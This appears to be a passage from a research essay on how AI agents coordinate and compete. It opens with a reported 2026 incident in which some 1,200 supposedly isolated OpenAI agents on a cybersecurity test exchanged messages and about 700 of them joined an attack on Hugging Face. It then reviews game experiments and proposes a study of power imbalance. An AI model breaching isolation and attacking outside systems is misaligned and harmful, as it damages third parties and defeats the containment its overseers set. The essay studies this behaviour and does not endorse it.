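In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated at OpenAI for six days and published its findings in August. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 joined the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents worked together over several days. So large numbers of agents can coordinate without being designed to, even when their developer means to keep them apart. But these agents all came from one developer and were taking the same test, so the incident is weak evidence about how AIs with different goals would behave.

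*Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026) reports a controlled experiment with 13 newer models from five developers, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The agents had to predict the values of mathematical functions. Their instructions mentioned a shared message board but didn't ask them to use it, and they communicated anyway. Every agent in a run used the same model, and each agent's score depended only on its own functions, so sharing what it had learned didn't lower its score. Agents competing for the same chips might communicate much less.

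### What these experiments can't show

Most of these agents have goals that a researcher has just given them. Chupilkin's agents prefer to attack a peaceful opponent because the prompt ranks that outcome first, and Payne's models value territory because they are playing national leaders. An AI whose goals came from its training might be either more or less willing to take risks with them. The experiments are better evidence about how models reason once they have a goal than about which goals they will have.

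The stakes are also imaginary, since a model that fires a nuclear missile in a game kills nobody and loses nothing. It may be imitating the leaders in the novels and histories it learned from. None of the agents has a large lead in real resources, either. Borah's king is powerful only because the rules let it take more, and it is no more intelligent than the agents it exploits.

The results also vary too much between models to support predictions about AI in general. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) found that in a game about contributing to a common fund, Claude cooperated 100% of the time, DeepSeek 64% and Qwen never. In prisoner's dilemma studies, people cooperate in about 20% to 50% of choices. Every model in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) cooperated either far more than that or not at all. If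 two models from the same year can differ this much, a superintelligence could differ from both.

A better experiment would give one agent a real lead and vary the size of that lead. Suppose three agents from different developers share a computing budget, and each needs computing power for its own long task, such as proving theorems or designing a chip. Their instructions describe only the task and never mention winning. An agent can use its computing power for its task, for defence or for an attack. An attack destroys a tenth of the losing side's computing power and gives the rest to the winner. The agents keep what they hold for weeks, so a loss would stop them from finishing their work.

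The researchers would start agent A with 40%, 45%, 60% or 90% of the computing power and divide the rest between B and C. They would also vary how well the agents can commit themselves by allowing no messages, messages, or contracts that the software enforces, which makes 12 combinations in total. The standard error of an attack rate near 50% would be about 11 percentage points with 20 games per combination, the number Chupilkin ran for each model and version, and 2.5 points with 400 games.

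If weaker agents unite because they understand the danger, B and C should ally often when A has 45%, since together they can still win, and much less often when A has 60%. If deals depend on trust, enforceable contracts should reduce A's attacks even when A has 90%, as long as B and C offer it more than it could expect from fighting. The researchers could then let A's share grow during the game. If A did not attack under an enforceable contract but attacked under an unenforceable promise as soon as its lead grew, that would be good evidence for the commitment problem. If A attacked even when an enforceable contract offered it more than it could expect from fighting, the theory of bargaining would be a poor guide to how such agents behave.
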